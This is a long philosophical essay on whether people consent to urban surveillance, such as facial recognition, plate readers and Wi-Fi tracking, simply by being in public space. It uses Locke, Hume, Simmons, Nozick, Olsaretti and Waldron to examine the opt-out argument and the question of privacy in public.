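# Opting out of surveillance by avoiding public space, and what it means for consent to urban sensing

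## What the opt-out argument says

Urban sensing is the collection of data about people and vehicles in a city through cameras, plate readers, Wi-Fi counters and similar devices. Police forces, councils, transport operators and private companies all do it, and they rarely ask permission from the people they record. Defenders of the practice usually argue that people who enter a public street know that others can see them, and that anyone who dislikes the cameras is free to stay away, so those who come have agreed to be recorded. Philosophers call this tacit consent, meaning consent that a person gives by conduct, such as staying or not objecting, instead of by words.

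Critics make the opt-out argument that being in public is not consent to being recorded there, because the freedom to stay away is worth little when cameras cover the places where people have to be. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, observed that governments and companies often use consent to justify facial recognition, and that many proposals for regulating it include consent rules. If the critics are right, an operator who relied on presence as consent needs some other justification.

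### What the sensors collect, and who runs them

Ordinary video is the most familiar kind of data. A plate reader (ALPR, in the United States) is a more specialised camera that photographs passing vehicles and logs the plate, place and time. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police point the cameras at a set area and stream images of everyone who passes through it to the recognition system, which turns each person's facial features into a numerical signature and looks for a match. The system discards a face that matches nobody, according to a leaflet from the force. If it finds a match, it alerts officers, who check it and decide whether to speak to the person.

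Phones and travel cards also produce data. The LinkNYC kiosks in New York offer free Wi-Fi, phone calls and charging. Green (2019) wrote in the New York Times article *Smile, Your City Is Watching You* that once a phone joins the network, the system records its location whenever it comes within 150 feet of a kiosk. The operator stores a unique identifier for the device but no name or email address, and calls the data anonymous. Green disputed this because millions of location records can reveal where a person goes and much about how they live.

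The police are one operator among many. A consortium of companies owns the LinkNYC kiosks. According to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026), Preston and North Tyneside councils in the north of England each run more than 100 facial recognition cameras, and Preston lists anti-social behaviour among its reasons. Wegmans, an American supermarket chain, collects facial recognition data without disclosing how long it keeps them, according to *CityOS* (Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

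A single camera whose footage disappears within minutes gives its operator a view of one corner. A camera network combines the records of many cameras in one searchable database. The largest example in these debates is the network that Flock, an American company, has built around its plate readers. The campaign site DeFlock The USA used a researcher's dataset to count 123,638 Flock cameras in service, along with 15,807 acoustic sensors, in *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026). The site opposes the cameras, but its camera count is hardly partisan, since it is close to the company's own figure. Thousands of police agencies search the shared database, according to the site's *One Camera Network, Thousands of Police Logins* (2026). Hively (2026) reports in *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* that Flock's systems also log vehicle features, pedestrians and drone footage,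 and that private customers can search them as well as the police.

Storage matters because it allows aggregation, which combines many observations into a record that reveals more than any one of them. A single sighting of a car on a Tuesday morning reveals little, but six months of sightings can show where the driver works, which clinic they visit and whose house they sleep at. *Edge Computing for IoT-Enabled Smart Cities* (2026) lists routines, sensitive visits, social links and vulnerabilities among the things analysts can infer from location traces, Wi-Fi detections and travel-card histories.

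The same cameras can collect very little about people or track them across a city. Cavicchioli and colleagues imagine a city that wants three services from cameras it already has at its junctions: warnings to pedestrians about approaching cars, hourly traffic counts, and a map of how people move between neighbourhoods. The warnings need only a moment of footage, which doesn't have to be stored. But the easy way to make the map is to send every feed to a central store and follow people from junction to junction. Blurring faces would not help much, because gait, body shape and clothing can also identify people. Cavicchioli and colleagues propose software that would provide all three services without creating a citywide record of people's movements, but nothing obliges a city to use it.

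### The stay-away defence at its strongest

The defence deserves a better statement than its critics usually give it. It starts from the fact that streets are open to view. A shopkeeper sees who goes by, and a constable may stand on a corner and look at every face without asking anyone's leave. Older ethical theory agreed: people on pavements and streets appeared "in plain sight" and so had no privacy there, in the summary by Boeing, Batty and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Analytics*. (American courts have their own version, the test of whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy.)

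The same idea guides academic research. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), a team filmed travellers moving around cleaning robots at an airport, under guidelines that require no consent for recording in public places. The researchers held their cameras in plain view. They also noted that they could not feasibly ask each of the hundreds of people who walked through the recordings, and that the airport authority already had the space under extensive video surveillance.

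The defender also says that people know about the cameras. The British Transport Police promise signs and QR codes at every facial recognition deployment. The force began a trial on the London Underground at Victoria station on 11 August 2026 and planned to move it around other stations until November. The headline of TechRadar's *If you visit the London Underground, your face may be scanned* advertised advice on how to avoid the scans.

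The last premise is that entry is voluntary. In its *Frequently asked questions*, British Transport Police responds to the question of whether people can opt out of scanning by offering alternative routes around the deployment area. It adds that nobody is legally required to take part, and that "Participation is voluntary."

These points have force. We normally infer that people accept what happens at a place when they know about it, could easily go elsewhere, and still walk in. A spectator who buys a front-row seat at a televised match has a weak complaint about appearing on television. Asking everyone for consent would also be impractical. People in the street may carry no device and never log in to the system, so it would have no way to ask them on a screen. If every camera needed spoken consent from every passer-by, a city could not run even a camera that warns pedestrians about a turning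 lorry.

However, the defence works only where all three points hold for the same system. The station trial comes close, since it occupies a marked zone for a limited time and passengers can walk round it. Little of that applies to a database of plate records from more than a hundred thousand cameras.

### The argument against it

The opt-out argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Consent to something requires a real option to refuse it.
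2. The only way to refuse a camera network is to leave public space.
3. Nobody can live without public space.
4. So presence in public space is not consent to the camera network.

The argument is logically valid. If people can refuse surveillance only by avoiding public space, and nobody can avoid public space, then nobody has a real option to refuse, and so nobody's presence there amounts to consent. Anyone who disputes the conclusion has to reject a premise, and the premises need quite different kinds of evidence.

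Whether consent requires a real option to refuse is a question for philosophy and law, but much of the smart-city literature assumes that it does. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (2020), for instance, sets four conditions for informed consent: people know about the data collection, understand its purpose and future use, volunteer without manipulation, and are able to decide whether to take part. The difficulty is what counts as a "real" option. Many accounts say that consent is voluntary only if the person has an acceptable alternative, one they could choose without serious loss. But a patient who agrees to the only operation that will save their life has no acceptable alternative, and most people think the surgeon has valid consent. So anyone who says consent requires a real option to refuse needs to explain why sensing in the street differs from surgery.

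Whether leaving is the only way to refuse is an empirical question, and the answer varies from one system to the next. The relevant evidence includes maps of cameras, the share of streets they cover, and whether a person can get from home to work without passing one. Green wrote that to avoid tracking in a smart city "you must stay out of that city". This was partly a forecast of what would follow once the technology was in place. Seven years later, Cavicchioli and colleagues thought that pervasive tracking from place to place was still not the norm in most environments. The total number of cameras doesn't settle the question, because Flock's cameras could be dense along one commuter road and absent from the next, and a cyclist has no licence plate for them to read.

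London's Metropolitan Police plan to put facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Computer Weekly reported that these cameras run only during deployments, with officers present, and that the force draws up each watchlist less than 24 hours ahead and deletes it afterwards. On most afternoons, a Londoner can avoid this system without changing their plans. The premise that people can refuse surveillance only by avoiding public space is therefore weak for these cameras, but much stronger for plate readers that never switch off, at least for people who must drive.

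It seems too obvious to need evidence that nobody can live without public space. People leave home to work, buy food, see a doctor and take children to school, and those who have everything delivered depend on somebody else using the road. Some activities, such as protest marches, can only happen in public, so a person who avoids public space has to give them up. In May 2026 the police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, during an anti-immigration march in central London, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

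The dispute is over degree. Most people could use public space somewhat less, and the useful evidence is about what they would give up and who would lose the most. Green's example was the free Wi-Fi at the kiosks. A well-off New Yorker who dislikes the tracking can pay for a data plan, while a poorer one may have no other connection and so faces what he called a "data tax". Something similar is probably true of working from home and taking taxis.

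The conclusion follows from the premises, and it also has separate support, because people cannot consent to what they do not know about, even where a good alternative exists. According to Santa Clara University's *Notice and Consent in the Age of Smart Cities*, many city dwellers are unaware of the sensors around them and of what happens to the data. Boeing and colleagues add that understanding all the channels of surveillance would take extensive specialist knowledge. Both claims come from informed writers but still need testing with surveys and field experiments. If they are right, the defender can no longer use the point about known cameras and has no valid consent to rely on, whatever the maps show.

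### Three meanings of opting out

People on both sides use "opting out" for different acts, and the second premise is plausible or implausible depending on which they mean.

Avoiding the place means staying out of the street, the district or the whole city. This always prevents the cameras there from recording a person, but it is the most burdensome way to opt out.

Avoiding the sensor means continuing to use public space but taking another route, covering one's face or leaving the phone at home. The British Transport Police offer this option, and where it is possible, it is much less of a burden than avoiding public space. However, people need to know where the sensors are. The Metropolitan Police can move the lamppost cameras to follow what they call "emerging hotspots", so a route that was clear last month may not be clear today. People can cover their own webcams, but *Physically-intuitive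 Privacy and Security* (2026), which studies simple physical controls like this, leaves surveillance cameras as an unsolved case because people cannot manipulate sensors they do not own. Leaving the phone at home avoids a Wi-Fi counter but not a camera.

Withdrawing the data means walking past the sensor and then having the operator exclude or delete the record. Some American states let people opt out of the sharing of their browsing data, but a comparable right is scarce for city sensors. Anderson's *Citizens of Smart Cities Need a Way to Opt Out* reports on Gwen Shaffer, a professor who has led residents of Long Beach, California, on walks to spot the city's devices. She found that cities may disclose what they collect but rarely let people opt out. An operator can delete one person's images only after working out which images are theirs, so the objector may have to provide a picture of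 their face or a plate number.

Automatic deletion differs from opting out. The British Transport Police promise to immediately and permanently delete the image of anyone who is not on their database. This protects passengers and limits aggregation, but it applies to everyone alike and happens after the scan, so passengers have not refused anything.

The second premise is true only of systems that people cannot avoid and whose records they cannot have deleted. A city could defeat the opt-out argument without removing any cameras if it published the location of every plate reader or ran a deletion service that worked. It is less clear whether that would amount to consent. *Smart Cities* (2023) defines opting out as the withdrawal of implied consent, which assumes the point in dispute, that people had consented until they objected. Boeing and colleagues contrast sensors that record by default,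 where the individual has to act first, with wiretapping in the United States, where the police had to justify themselves to get a warrant before they could listen.

### Lacking consent and being wrong

The opt-out argument shows, at most, that people have not agreed to urban sensing, which is not enough to show that it shouldn't be done. Governments do many things without the consent of each person affected, such as collecting taxes and setting speed limits, and few people think the lack of consent alone makes them wrong. Similarly, data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. *Smart Cities* points out that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not require consent for tasks in the public interest, though it does expect notices.

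The London litigation concerned legality in this sense. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) heard a challenge to the lawfulness of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy. The court found the policy compatible with human rights law, and the losing side plans to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*. Such a ruling can be correct even if no Londoner consented to being scanned.

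People can also agree to sensing that is still objectionable. In 2020 Busan Eco Delta City, a South Korean smart-city development, included a consent form for the use of personal data in its housing application. Applicants who signed gave explicit consent, but *Smart Cities* questions whether consent is voluntary when it is a condition of living somewhere. Selinger and Hartzog go further, calling consent a "broken regulatory mechanism" for facial surveillance, partly because the risks are too opaque for any individual to judge and partly because some of the interests at stake are collective. If most of a city signs up, the few who refuse still live in a place where anonymity is unusual.

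Many of the loudest objections are of this second kind and do not depend on consent. After the cameras appeared at the London march, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch warned of a nation of suspects "tracked from the moment we leave our front door". Her complaint is about what the sensing does to public life. A critic who makes it has to show the damage, or show that people keep some privacy interests in places where others can see them.

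Defenders can give up on consent and still defend the cameras by pointing to a statute, to public benefit, or to collective authorisation, meaning approval by a public body or a vote in place of each person's agreement. The airport researchers did something like this when they got written permission from the airport authority. An operator who relies on consent can answer an objector by pointing to the objector's own choice to be there, but one who relies on public benefit has to demonstrate it for the system as a whole. In the Metropolitan Police's six-month Croydon pilot, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned, and defenders who argued that people could stay away never had to show whether that was a good rate.

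## When presence counts as consent: the philosophical arguments

The idea that people can agree to something by using a road goes back at least to Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that only a person's own consent can put them under a government. Because hardly anyone gives that consent in words, he argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory tacitly agrees to obey its laws, whether they own land there, lodge there for a week or are "barely travelling freely on the highway". He accepted that this covers everyone inside the borders.

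The stay-away defence of cameras relies on a similar inference, that people who use the street accept what comes with it. But Locke's traveller accepts much less. He agrees only to obey the law, and only during his visit, because the obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment". Even a convinced follower of Locke would therefore need a further argument to justify a town keeping plate-reader records after the driver has gone home.

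The Scottish philosopher David Hume had two objections to Locke's view, and the more famous one concerns how hard it is to leave. In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can freely choose to leave his country. He wrote that we might as well say a man freely consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. The claim that nobody can live without public space descends from this argument.

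Hume also argued that implied consent can exist only where a person thinks the matter depends on their choice. People born under a government, he said, believe they owe it allegiance by birth, so it would be absurd to infer that they chose it. By the same reasoning, someone who regards cameras as a fixture of city life has not agreed to them by walking past, even if an easy detour was available.

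Hume thought tacit consent was possible, and found its truest form in the foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws. By that reasoning, a tourist who reads about London's facial recognition cameras and books the trip anyway comes closer to consenting to them than someone who grew up in Croydon.

### Five conditions and a driver

The American philosopher A. John Simmons worked these complaints into a test. For Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, to consent is to give someone else a special right to act where normally only you may act, and to do so knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily. He thought that tacit consent binds people just as firmly as the spoken kind. In his example, a company chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone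 has agreed. Simmons argued that silence has this meaning only under five conditions:

1. The situation makes it clear that consent is in question, and the person knows it.
2. There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person can tell when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences.

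The last two conditions are fairly easy for the person seeking consent to meet. A chairman who asks objectors to cut off an arm fails both, and one who asks them to do a back handspring fails the fourth. But a board member who keeps quiet out of nervousness, or for fear of losing a lift to the station, has still consented.

Suppose the police in a town have put license plate readers on all the main roads and keep the sightings in a searchable database. A woman who works at the hospital across town drives past four of the readers each way and has never objected.

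She may not know that the cameras are there, or she may take them for speed cameras. Signs would solve that problem, but would not satisfy the first condition on their own. She also has to understand that driving past will count as her answer to a request for consent, and a sign that announces plate readers contains no such request. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made this point with an example, which appears in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, of a park notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. People who read it and walk in typically intend to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation. They may well have a duty to follow the rules, but it doesn't come from their consent.

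The second condition requires a period for objecting, and nobody gave her one. The council may have held a public meeting before it signed the contract, but commuters from the next county and people who moved to the town later had no chance to object. A resident who spoke against the cameras was opposing the whole system, and her objection would not have kept her own plate out of the log.

A defender could answer the third condition by arguing that the period for objecting lasts until the hospital worker reaches the camera, since she can turn off the road before then. This reply works only if she knows where the cameras are. It also means she has to object again every morning for as long as she works at the hospital.

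Under the fourth condition, she can object by taking another road, travelling without the car, or staying at home. (Covering the plate is illegal in most places.) Objecting is easy if a parallel street has no cameras, but not if the town has only one bridge and the police have put a reader on it.

The fifth condition depends on what she stands to lose. Simmons did not count nervousness or a missed lift as too great a loss, so he would presumably not count ten extra minutes in the car either, but losing her job would be different.

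Whether the last two conditions are met depends on camera locations and the driver's circumstances, but the first two fail for most drivers wherever the cameras are. The opt-out argument rests on the lack of any way to refuse, but even a driver with an easy detour has not consented if nobody asked her.

A town could meet all five conditions by writing to every registered owner, explaining the system, and giving them six weeks to return a form that excludes their plate. Silence after the deadline would then count as consent. Few police forces would like this plan, because a car thief could opt out as easily as anyone else. That is a good reason not to make plate readers depend on consent, but a defender who gives it is now justifying them by public benefit.

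### Being bound as if one had consented

Simmons thought Locke had confused consent with something that resembles it. Some acts are signs of consent because local conventions make them express an intention to agree, as silence does in the boardroom. Other acts only "imply" consent, which they can do in three ways.

Conduct can show that a person would have agreed if asked, as when a driver tells her friends that she feels safer with the plate readers. Other conduct makes sense only if the person is ready to agree, as when a resident campaigns for the cameras. An act can also bind a person morally as though they had consented. For example, someone who joins a baseball game has to accept the umpire's decisions despite never having agreed to them.

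Simmons argued that none of these is consent. In particular, approving of something does not give anyone a right to do it. If 80 per cent of a town's residents like the cameras, the council has a good reason to vote for the cameras, but those residents have not consented just by liking them, and the other 20 per cent certainly haven't consented.

The baseball case is the most useful to a defender of cameras, because the player's obligation comes from fairness. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed this idea into the principle of fair play: people who benefit from a joint scheme in which others accept limits on their liberty owe the scheme their own share. If plate readers help the police recover stolen cars, then perhaps every driver owes the town a record of her movements. Simmons, following Rawls, replied that people have to accept a benefit and not merely receive it. If a stranger mows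 your lawn while you are away, you have received a benefit, but you would have accepted it if he had asked first and you had agreed. The driver seems closer to the owner who was away. However, Simmons's first rough definition of acceptance covers anyone who wants the benefit, or who at least doesn't try to avoid it. Many drivers do want the police to find stolen cars, so they may well owe something to the scheme. The argument is much weaker for a driver who has tried to avoid the scheme.

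Most later writers have sided with Simmons about governments. According to *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, tacit consent must be knowing and voluntary, and only unusual cases meet these conditions. But tacit consent still has defenders. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats it as a lawyer might, as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. A camera operator could then presume that passers-by agree, but would have to give them a way to show that they do not. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, drops residence as a sign of consent and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Under this definition, a driver who has written to the council to protest has not consented, however often she uses the road. Both proposals give camera operators less room to claim consent than the stay-away defence, under which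 even the loudest objector consents by leaving the house.

### What makes a choice voluntary

The opt-out argument starts from the claim that consent requires a real option to refuse. Some philosophers judge whether an option is real by how bad the alternatives are, and others by who made them bad. The same disagreement arises in European data protection law, which requires consent to be "freely given".

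Serena Olsaretti defends the first approach. In *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, she says that a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. She uses an objective standard of well-being to decide which alternatives are acceptable. G. A. Cohen had used a similar test to argue that workers without other means of support are forced to sell their labour. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells two of Olsaretti's cases. Daisy wants to leave her city, which is surrounded by desert. She is free to go because nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily because the journey would kill her. Wendy cannot cross the fence around her city, so she is not free to leave. She stays voluntarily, though, because she is content there and the lack of alternatives is not her reason for staying.

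On Olsaretti's account, whether a choice is voluntary depends as much on the person's reason for making it as on the options available. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, gives the example of someone whose only alternative to a job is starvation, but who would keep the job even with better options. On this account, the person works voluntarily. Similarly, two nurses could drive over the same bridge past the same plate reader, one voluntarily because she would take that route even if she had others, and the other non-voluntarily because she hates the cameras but has no other way to get to work. The plate reader records both in the same way, so the police cannot tell which nurse is there voluntarily.

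Whether someone acts voluntarily also depends on their beliefs. Colburn imagines a robber who threatens two bank managers. Hilda opens the safe because she believes the gun is loaded, although it is empty. Grace believes the gun is empty, although it is loaded, and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. Hilda acts non-voluntarily and Grace acts voluntarily, regardless of whether the gun is loaded. Olsaretti agreed with Colburn about this. It follows that a driver who wrongly believes every road has a plate reader may pass one non-voluntarily even if a parallel street has none. For its consent defence to succeed, a police force would have to publish a map of its plate readers.

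Colburn also proposed that an alternative is unacceptable only if it involves a loss so serious that we could not reasonably expect a person to bear it. The loss can fall on people whose well-being the chooser treats as her own. Losing a livelihood or failing to get a sick child to hospital is above this threshold, while a quarter of an hour in traffic is well below it.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued that a choice among bad options is voluntary if nature set the limits. If other people set them, whether it is voluntary depends on whether those people had the right to act as they did. He imagined twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is as a spouse. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, and so on down to the last two, who can marry each other or nobody. Nozick held that they marry voluntarily, because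 everyone above them was entitled to choose as they did. He applied the same reasoning to a worker who has to take a job or starve. Alan Wertheimer later took a related view, that a proposal coerces someone only if it threatens to leave them worse off than a baseline, and that what people are morally entitled to can set this baseline.

These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same camera. Suppose the town had the right to put the plate reader on its only bridge. On Nozick's account, the nurse who hates the cameras crosses voluntarily even if the alternative is losing her job, but on Olsaretti's account she does not. Now suppose the police had no right to install the camera, but there is an unwatched bridge two minutes upstream. On Olsaretti's account, crossing the watched bridge would be voluntary because the nurse has an acceptable alternative. On a literal reading of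 Nozick, it is non-voluntary because the police limited her options without the right to do so.

Nozick's test is a serious problem for anyone who defends cameras by arguing that the town may record drivers because they agreed to it. On this test, we can call a driver's choice voluntary only after establishing that the town was entitled to put the camera there. If we already know that the town was entitled to record her, her consent adds nothing. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, objected that Nozick's definition is "moralised", meaning that judgements about rights are built into it, and that libertarians rely on it to justify the market. A camera defender who borrowed the definition would be making the same circular argument.

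Olsaretti's test has problems too. Bornschein pointed out that if choices made for lack of acceptable alternatives do not count, then contracts between very poor people become unenforceable, which would make it harder for them to borrow or start a business. By the same test, a New Yorker who depends on the free Wi-Fi kiosks could not validly agree to their tracking, while a richer neighbour could. It seems wrong to tell someone that she is too poor for her agreement to count, though holding her to it may be just as bad.

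Surgery is the harder case, since the surgeon has valid consent even when the patient's only alternative is to die. This does not refute Olsaretti's account, which she offered as a condition for holding people responsible for the bad consequences of their choices. But it shows that the first step of the opt-out argument is too strong if "a real option to refuse" means an option without serious loss.

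The step can be repaired by saying that consent is invalid when the party who wants it has attached a serious loss to refusing. If the patient refuses the operation, the surgeon stops, and the illness that then harms her is not the surgeon's doing. The driver can refuse the recording only by giving up the road, and the police tied the road to the recording. This version takes the idea of a serious loss from Olsaretti and the question of who caused it from Nozick, but it does not require us to decide in advance who had a right to do what. It also explains the doubt about the South Korean housing application, where the developer made the home depend on signing a data consent form.

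### People with nowhere else to be

Most people need public space to some degree, but some have nowhere else to be. Waldron (1991), in *Homelessness and the Issue of Freedom*, started from the truism that everything people do has to be done somewhere. Property rules determine who may be where. Unlike people with homes, homeless people have no private place they can enter when they like, so they need an owner's permission to be anywhere except in places that the public holds in common, such as streets, parks and subways. Waldron provocatively concluded that homeless people are free in America "only to the extent that our society is communist".

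Waldron then turned to the laws that American cities were passing against sleeping in parks and subways. A person who may not sleep in public and has no private place to sleep may not sleep anywhere, though each law looks modest because people can still sleep at home. He deliberately used an ordinary definition of freedom, under which people are free to be in a place if nobody may lawfully remove or punish them for being there.

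Waldron's argument is about bans, and a camera isn't a ban. A man who sleeps in a doorway is, in Waldron's sense, just as free to stay there with a camera above it. But he can't refuse to be recorded, and he can't express agreement by being there, because he would have to be there whatever he thought of the camera. In a city like Preston, where the council's reasons for facial recognition include tackling anti-social behaviour, he could also lose the doorway because of the recording, since people who live outdoors are easily accused of such behaviour.

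The argument has to proceed person by person, because a homeless man's lack of choice does not show that a banker has none. But the stay-away defence is a general rule that treats both men's presence as consent. Street traders, couriers, bus drivers and teenagers who share a bedroom have more choice than the homeless man but less than the banker. An operator relying on presence as consent would need to identify who could realistically have stayed away, and it has no way to do so.

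Waldron's argument about responsibility also bears on people who do have homes. He conceded that no single owner intends a homeless person to have nowhere to go. Each owner just excludes him from one property, in effect telling him, "Anywhere but here." But Waldron argued that owners have a good idea of how other owners behave, and that it would be disingenuous for any of them to claim they expected somebody else to let him in.

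Camera operators are in a similar position when they tell people to go elsewhere. A council with cameras on the high street can suggest the shopping centre, the centre's owner can suggest the station, and the police at the station can suggest the high street. Each suggestion is reasonable only if the other places are unwatched. The British Transport Police's offer of another route around a facial recognition deployment is fair while the cameras cover only one part of one station. It would be much less fair if every route out of the station had cameras.

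### Attaching conditions to the use of a street

A defender may admit that people need the streets and still insist that using them comes with conditions. Locke took this view of land, writing that anyone who inherits or buys part of a country's territory "must take it with the condition it is under", which is submission to the government there. Many conditions on using roads are unobjectionable. Drivers need a licence and a number plate, both of which identify them, and few people think this violates their freedom of movement.

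The objection is that a public authority may not require people to give up one right in order to use another. A shopkeeper can refuse to serve people, so she can let them in on the condition that they are filmed. A council cannot ban a law-abiding resident from the high street because he dislikes cameras. Waldron described common property as places that anyone may use without permission. If people don't need the council's permission to walk down the street, the council has nothing to offer them in exchange for their privacy. In Wertheimer's terms, they are already entitled to the street, so "accept the recording or stay at home" leaves them with less than they were entitled to, which makes it more like a threat than an offer.

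Taken too far, this would rule out speed limits. Waldron's own discussion suggests where to draw the line. He separated rules that keep a public place usable by everyone, such as those against obstruction and jaywalking, from rules that forbid certain behaviour there whether or not it gets in anyone's way. A speed camera that photographs only speeding cars enforces a rule of the first kind, since speeding endangers others on the road. A database of every driver's movements isn't needed for sharing the road, and its main use is to investigate crimes, many of which have nothing to do with traffic. That could justify the database, but it doesn't make being tracked an inherent condition of using roads.

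The objection also depends on people having a right not to be recorded in public, and many defenders deny that they do. If people have no such right, the town is not asking them to waive anything, and the recording is like any other feature of the street.

### Where going in does count as accepting

A critic of cameras has to take three replies seriously. One is that people who knowingly take a risk cannot complain if it leads to harm. Lawyers call this assumption of risk, and use it, for example, against spectators who sue after a ball hits them. On this view, a driver who knows about the cameras and drives anyway has accepted the consequences. American judges have argued over a related idea in *Chatrie*, a case about whether phone users voluntarily share their location with Google.

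The reply has some force for being seen. Anyone who goes out risks being noticed by a neighbour and has no complaint if that happens. But taking a risk is different from giving permission. A man who walks home through a rough district at night knows that someone may rob him, but he has not given the robber any right to his wallet. The spectator hit by a stray ball loses her case because ordinary play is legitimate and an occasional stray ball is part of it. So the reply works only if the recording is already legitimate on other grounds, which is the same circularity that made Nozick's test useless to the defender.

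The second reply is that avoidance does not have to be total. The driver could take the back streets on some days, shop in the next town, or cycle to see friends. If she does none of these things, the record of those trips is her own doing. Joseph Tussman made a similar argument about residents who could emigrate. According to Simmons, Tussman thought that people who call a choice involuntary because the alternative is unpleasant "confuse convenience with necessity". Simmons agreed that such a choice might be voluntary but denied that this was enough to make staying a sign of consent. He also thought emigration is worse than unpleasant for most people, because they cannot take their home, family and friends with them.

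Avoiding a camera is usually far easier than emigrating, so Tussman's point is stronger here than in its original setting. A plate reader on one of her routes does not leave a driver helpless. But the point does not apply to the whole record of her trips. She might be able to skip a trip to the garden centre but not her commute, and the town's database stores them together. Most of what the database reveals about her probably comes from the trips she cannot avoid, since those are the ones she repeats.

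The third reply is that entry obviously implies acceptance in some places, such as the stadium at a televised match. The five conditions explain why a fan there can't object to appearing in a crowd shot. The broadcast is common knowledge, and the ticket terms can mention it. The fan can decide at any time before he reaches the gates. He can refuse by not buying a ticket, and he then misses only an afternoon at the stadium, since he can still watch the match at home. The organiser is also entitled to turn people away, so it can set terms for entry. A street differs from a stadium on nearly all of these points, and so does a railway station on most days. A clearly marked trial in one part of a station comes much closer to the stadium case.

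Even at the stadium, the fan has accepted only what he could expect. He knows that a camera may show his face to viewers at home. Accepting that does not permit the club to compare every face at the turnstile with a watchlist and record who attended with whom. The club would have to ask for his consent to these uses separately, before he buys the ticket.

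## Whether being watched in public wrongs anyone

The lack of an opt-out matters only if people have a claim against being recorded. Residents cannot opt out of seeing a neighbour's yellow house, but few would say the neighbour needed their consent to paint it. Some philosophers think recording people in the street likewise requires no consent. Others think it wrongs people, but they disagree about why it does and when the wrong begins.

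Suppose Ruth walks to a clinic on her town's high street every Thursday. One week a neighbour glances out of a window and sees her go in. A council camera across the road films every visit, and the council keeps the footage for a year, though nobody watches it. Then a police officer runs a photograph of Ruth's face through the footage from all the town's cameras and gets a dated list of places she has visited, including the clinic, a trade union office and a friend's flat. Almost everyone accepts the glance, and most of the writers below object to the list. They disagree most about the unwatched footage.

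### The sceptics

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that there is no distinct right to privacy. According to Tunick's *Privacy in Public Places* (2009), she held that whatever we call a violation of privacy violates some other right, such as a right over our own person or our property. In one of her examples, a man keeps a picture in a locked safe and somebody uses an X-ray device to look at it. This wrongs him because he owns the picture, and owners may decide who sees their things. On Thomson's view, Ruth has to say which of her other rights the council infringed when it filmed her. She would struggle to answer, because the council did not touch her, enter her home or take anything she owns.

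A more common argument is that people have a right to privacy, but not in public. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, called this the "knock-down" argument because it had persuaded so many philosophers, judges and companies. If you walk through town in a red sweater, everyone can see what you are wearing. The information is trivial, and you made no effort to hide it. Other people would lose a good deal of freedom if they had to look away, forget what they saw or keep quiet about it. So you cannot complain if they look, remember and tell others.

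The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman argued in 1976 that people need privacy to form a conception of themselves, but he conceded that it does not include a right never to be seen on a crowded street.

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg gave the argument its best-known form in 2007. He imagined Mrs Aremac, an old woman who can no longer walk well enough to join in the life of her street, so she watches it from an armchair at her window. She does nothing wrong. She can follow an unusual passer-by with her eyes, much as a modern camera can zoom and track, and people in the street may not know that she is there. Ryberg asked why a camera on the third floor should be a moral problem if she is not. He answered that the camera does not violate anyone's right to privacy, although he allowed that people have legitimate interests in privacy in public and that cameras could be wrong for other reasons.

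Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that if an act does not violate the right to privacy, doing it for longer cannot violate the right either. On their view, then, a camera does not violate the right merely because it never stops watching. They hold that the right does not protect people even against gawking or stalking. Together with the Mrs Aremac case, the principle about duration would make all the filming of Ruth permissible, because if one glance is permissible, so is a year of glances.

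### What separates a camera from a window

The first replies to Ryberg focused on who is watching. Lever (2007, *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera*) agreed that no sensible account of privacy could condemn an old woman for looking out of her window. But she argued that Ryberg's comparison of the woman to a camera left out the politics. Mrs Aremac watches because it is the only way she can take part in the life around her, and nothing she sees affects what other people may do. A police camera exists to help enforce the law, so its use can affect the liberty and standing of the people it films.

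Lever argues that whether an act invades someone's privacy can depend on what the watcher was permitted to do as well as on what the watcher saw. A dinner guest and an intruder may see the same dining room, but only the guest was invited. In the same way, a government that puts a camera or a sentry at the end of Mrs Aremac's street needs a justification that she does not. If it has none, it can violate the residents' privacy even though it sees only what she sees.

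She also said that an old woman at a window and a camera watch differently. The woman daydreams and looks without noticing, while the camera records everything in front of it equally. The camera is more like a prying neighbour who spends less time at the window but takes in far more.

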